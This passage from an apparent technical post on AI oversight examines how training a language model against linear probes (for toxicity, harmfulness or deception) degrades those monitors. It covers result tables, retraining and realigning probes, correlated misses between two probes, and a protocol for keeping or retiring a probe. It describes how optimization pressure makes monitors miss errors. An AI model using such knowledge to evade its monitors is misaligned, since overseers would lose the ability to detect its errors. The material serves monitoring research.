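| DPO, one probe chooses | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| DPO, ten probes choose | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Fine-tuning, no penalty | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Fine-tuning, one probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
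| Fine-tuning, ten probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

After fine-tuning with a single probe as a penalty, the probe detected toxic replies with an AUROC of 0.942, compared with 0.974 without the penalty. Retraining the probe raised its AUROC to 0.973. Wehner and Fritz conclude that retraining often recovers similar accuracy, so a developer who can retrain has little need for many probes. They also suspect that the penalty mainly lowered all the probe's scores together, in which case a new threshold would restore much of the accuracy.

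The largest losses occurred in the DPO run where a text classifier chose the replies, without a probe. Wehner and Fritz suggest that choosing replies by probe score trains the model to keep the features the probe reads. That may be right, but each row is a single run tested on 100 prompts. If the AUROCs were computed from those 100 replies, the 0.770 is based on 11 toxic replies and has a standard error of about 0.09.

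The fine-tuning penalty also lowered toxicity only from 38% to 35%, so a probe that still works after it might fail under stronger optimization.

### How far retraining can go

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* reports that even where the fixed probe had failed, new linear probes fitted to the trained models had AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 for the two original models. When the researchers instead updated the probe after each of 50 training steps, harmful behaviour did fall and a newly fitted probe still worked. This supports the commenter who disagreed with Nanda about repeated retraining, at least for short runs. But when the researchers fitted the probe from scratch at each step, some later layers became harder to monitor.

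The main test used stored replies from a public dataset. It shows that the trained models still represent harmfulness in a readable way, but not that a fresh probe can find the harmful replies these models still write, which may be less obvious than the stored ones.

Retraining a probe doesn't always restore its full performance. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) followed a model through reinforcement learning on a coding reward. A probe fitted to the original model fell in performance from 0.864 to 0.714, while probes refitted during training ended at 0.792. Refitting therefore recovered about half of the loss. The remaining loss could mean that the model had lost some of the information, or that the information had become harder for a linear probe to read.

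If the update changed only the model's activations, the developer may not need new labels. Duan ran the same unlabelled texts through the original and updated models and fitted a map from the new activations back to the old ones. With that map, the original probes recovered at least half of their lost AUROC, or returned to above 0.70, in all 111 cases that needed repair. Neither this map nor a frozen copy of the original model helps if the errors are now worded in a way that the original probe would have missed.

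### Errors that two probes share

The case for a second probe assumes that its mistakes differ from the first probe's. As a comment under the post *the most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* puts it, training on one probe may ruin that probe, but not others that are uncorrelated with it. Keeping a probe out of training doesn't guarantee that its mistakes will differ. *Held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained* found that training against a language model monitor sometimes made a deception probe worse, and vice versa. In tests by Wong and colleagues, the accuracy of held-out judges fell by most of the amount that the training judge's accuracy fell.

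Suppose again that each of two probes misses 20% of errors. Both then miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of errors if the misses are independent, and 20% if they coincide. With ρ for the correlation between the misses,

share of errors missed by both = 0.04 + 0.16ρ

| Correlation between misses | Missed by both | Share of the first probe's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 60% |
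| 0.5 | 12% | 40% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% |

The misses of two probes can have a correlation of 0.25 without any connection between the probes. If half of all errors are so plain that neither probe misses them, and each probe independently misses 40% of the subtler half, then both miss 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 8% of all errors. *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* notes that medical statisticians expect correlated results from paired tests, such as two scans of the same patient. Two probes that read the same answer are similar to such paired tests.

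Different weights are weak evidence that two probes make different mistakes. Wehner and Fritz found an average cosine similarity of only 0.25 between their probes and took this as a sign of diversity. But probes with a low cosine similarity can still give nearly the same scores. For example, probes with weights (1, 2, 0) and (1, 0, 2) have a cosine similarity of 0.2. If the three entries of the activation are independent and have variances of 100, 1 and 1, the probes' scores have a correlation of 100/104 = 0.96, because the weights differ only on the entries that hardly vary.

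A developer should therefore use labelled errors to measure how much the two probes' misses overlap. The audit of passed outputs already supplies these errors, all of which the first probe missed. In the filtering example, 300 passed outputs would contain about 16 errors. A second probe that catches 13 of them adds a good deal, while one that catches only three adds little, even if its recall on ordinary outputs is 80%.

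The second probe also adds false alarms. If each probe flags 10% of right outputs independently, an alarm from either one will flag 19%.

### A protocol for keeping or retiring a probe

Before optimizing against a probe, the developer should:

1. Set aside prompts for the final test, and not use them to tune the probe, the threshold or n, because reused labels flatter whatever setting they helped to choose.
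2. Keep a copy of the original model and a stored set of labelled right and wrong outputs.
3. Fit a second probe, preferably with labels from a different source, and leave it out of every decision about the system.
4. Label a random sample of ordinary outputs, and record the error rate, AUROC, recall at the alarm threshold, calibration for each type of prompt, and the share of errors that both probes miss.

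Afterwards, the developer should label two new random samples, one from the outputs that users would receive and one from the outputs before any filter. The developer should then repeat the measurements on both samples, reading the activations once from the current model and once from the original. When the new samples contain few errors, the stored outputs help detect drift. The developer should repeat this whole process after any change to n, the threshold or the model.

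The decision to keep or retire a probe should depend on the labelled errors. A drop in precision or AUROC isn't enough to retire it, because precision falls whenever errors become rarer, and AUROC falls among filtered outputs even if the probe is as good as ever. A shift in the activations isn't enough either, since *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* found that probes could keep working after one. Nor is a near-zero readout a reason to keep the probe, a point made in the title of *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*.

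| Result on labelled, optimized outputs | Response |
|---|---|
| The ranking is good, but the probabilities or alarm rate are wrong | Refit the scores and threshold on these outputs |
| The ranking is good only with the original model's activations | Read from the original model, or realign or retrain the probe |
| The ranking is poor with both, but a newly fitted probe ranks well | Retire the old probe and test the new one on fresh labels |
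| No probe ranks clearly better than chance | Stop using probes to monitor these outputs, and check them by other means |

For results in between, the most useful figure is the number of undetected errors per 1,000 outputs, with the threshold refitted to keep the same false-positive rate as before. Suppose the original system makes 200 errors per 1,000 outputs and the probe catches 80% of them, so 40 go undetected. Optimization then cuts the errors to 80. If the probe catches 60% of those, 32 go undetected and it is still worth having. If it catches only 40%, 48 go undetected. Users then see fewer errors overall but more without a warning, and the developer should retire the probe as the monitor for those outputs.
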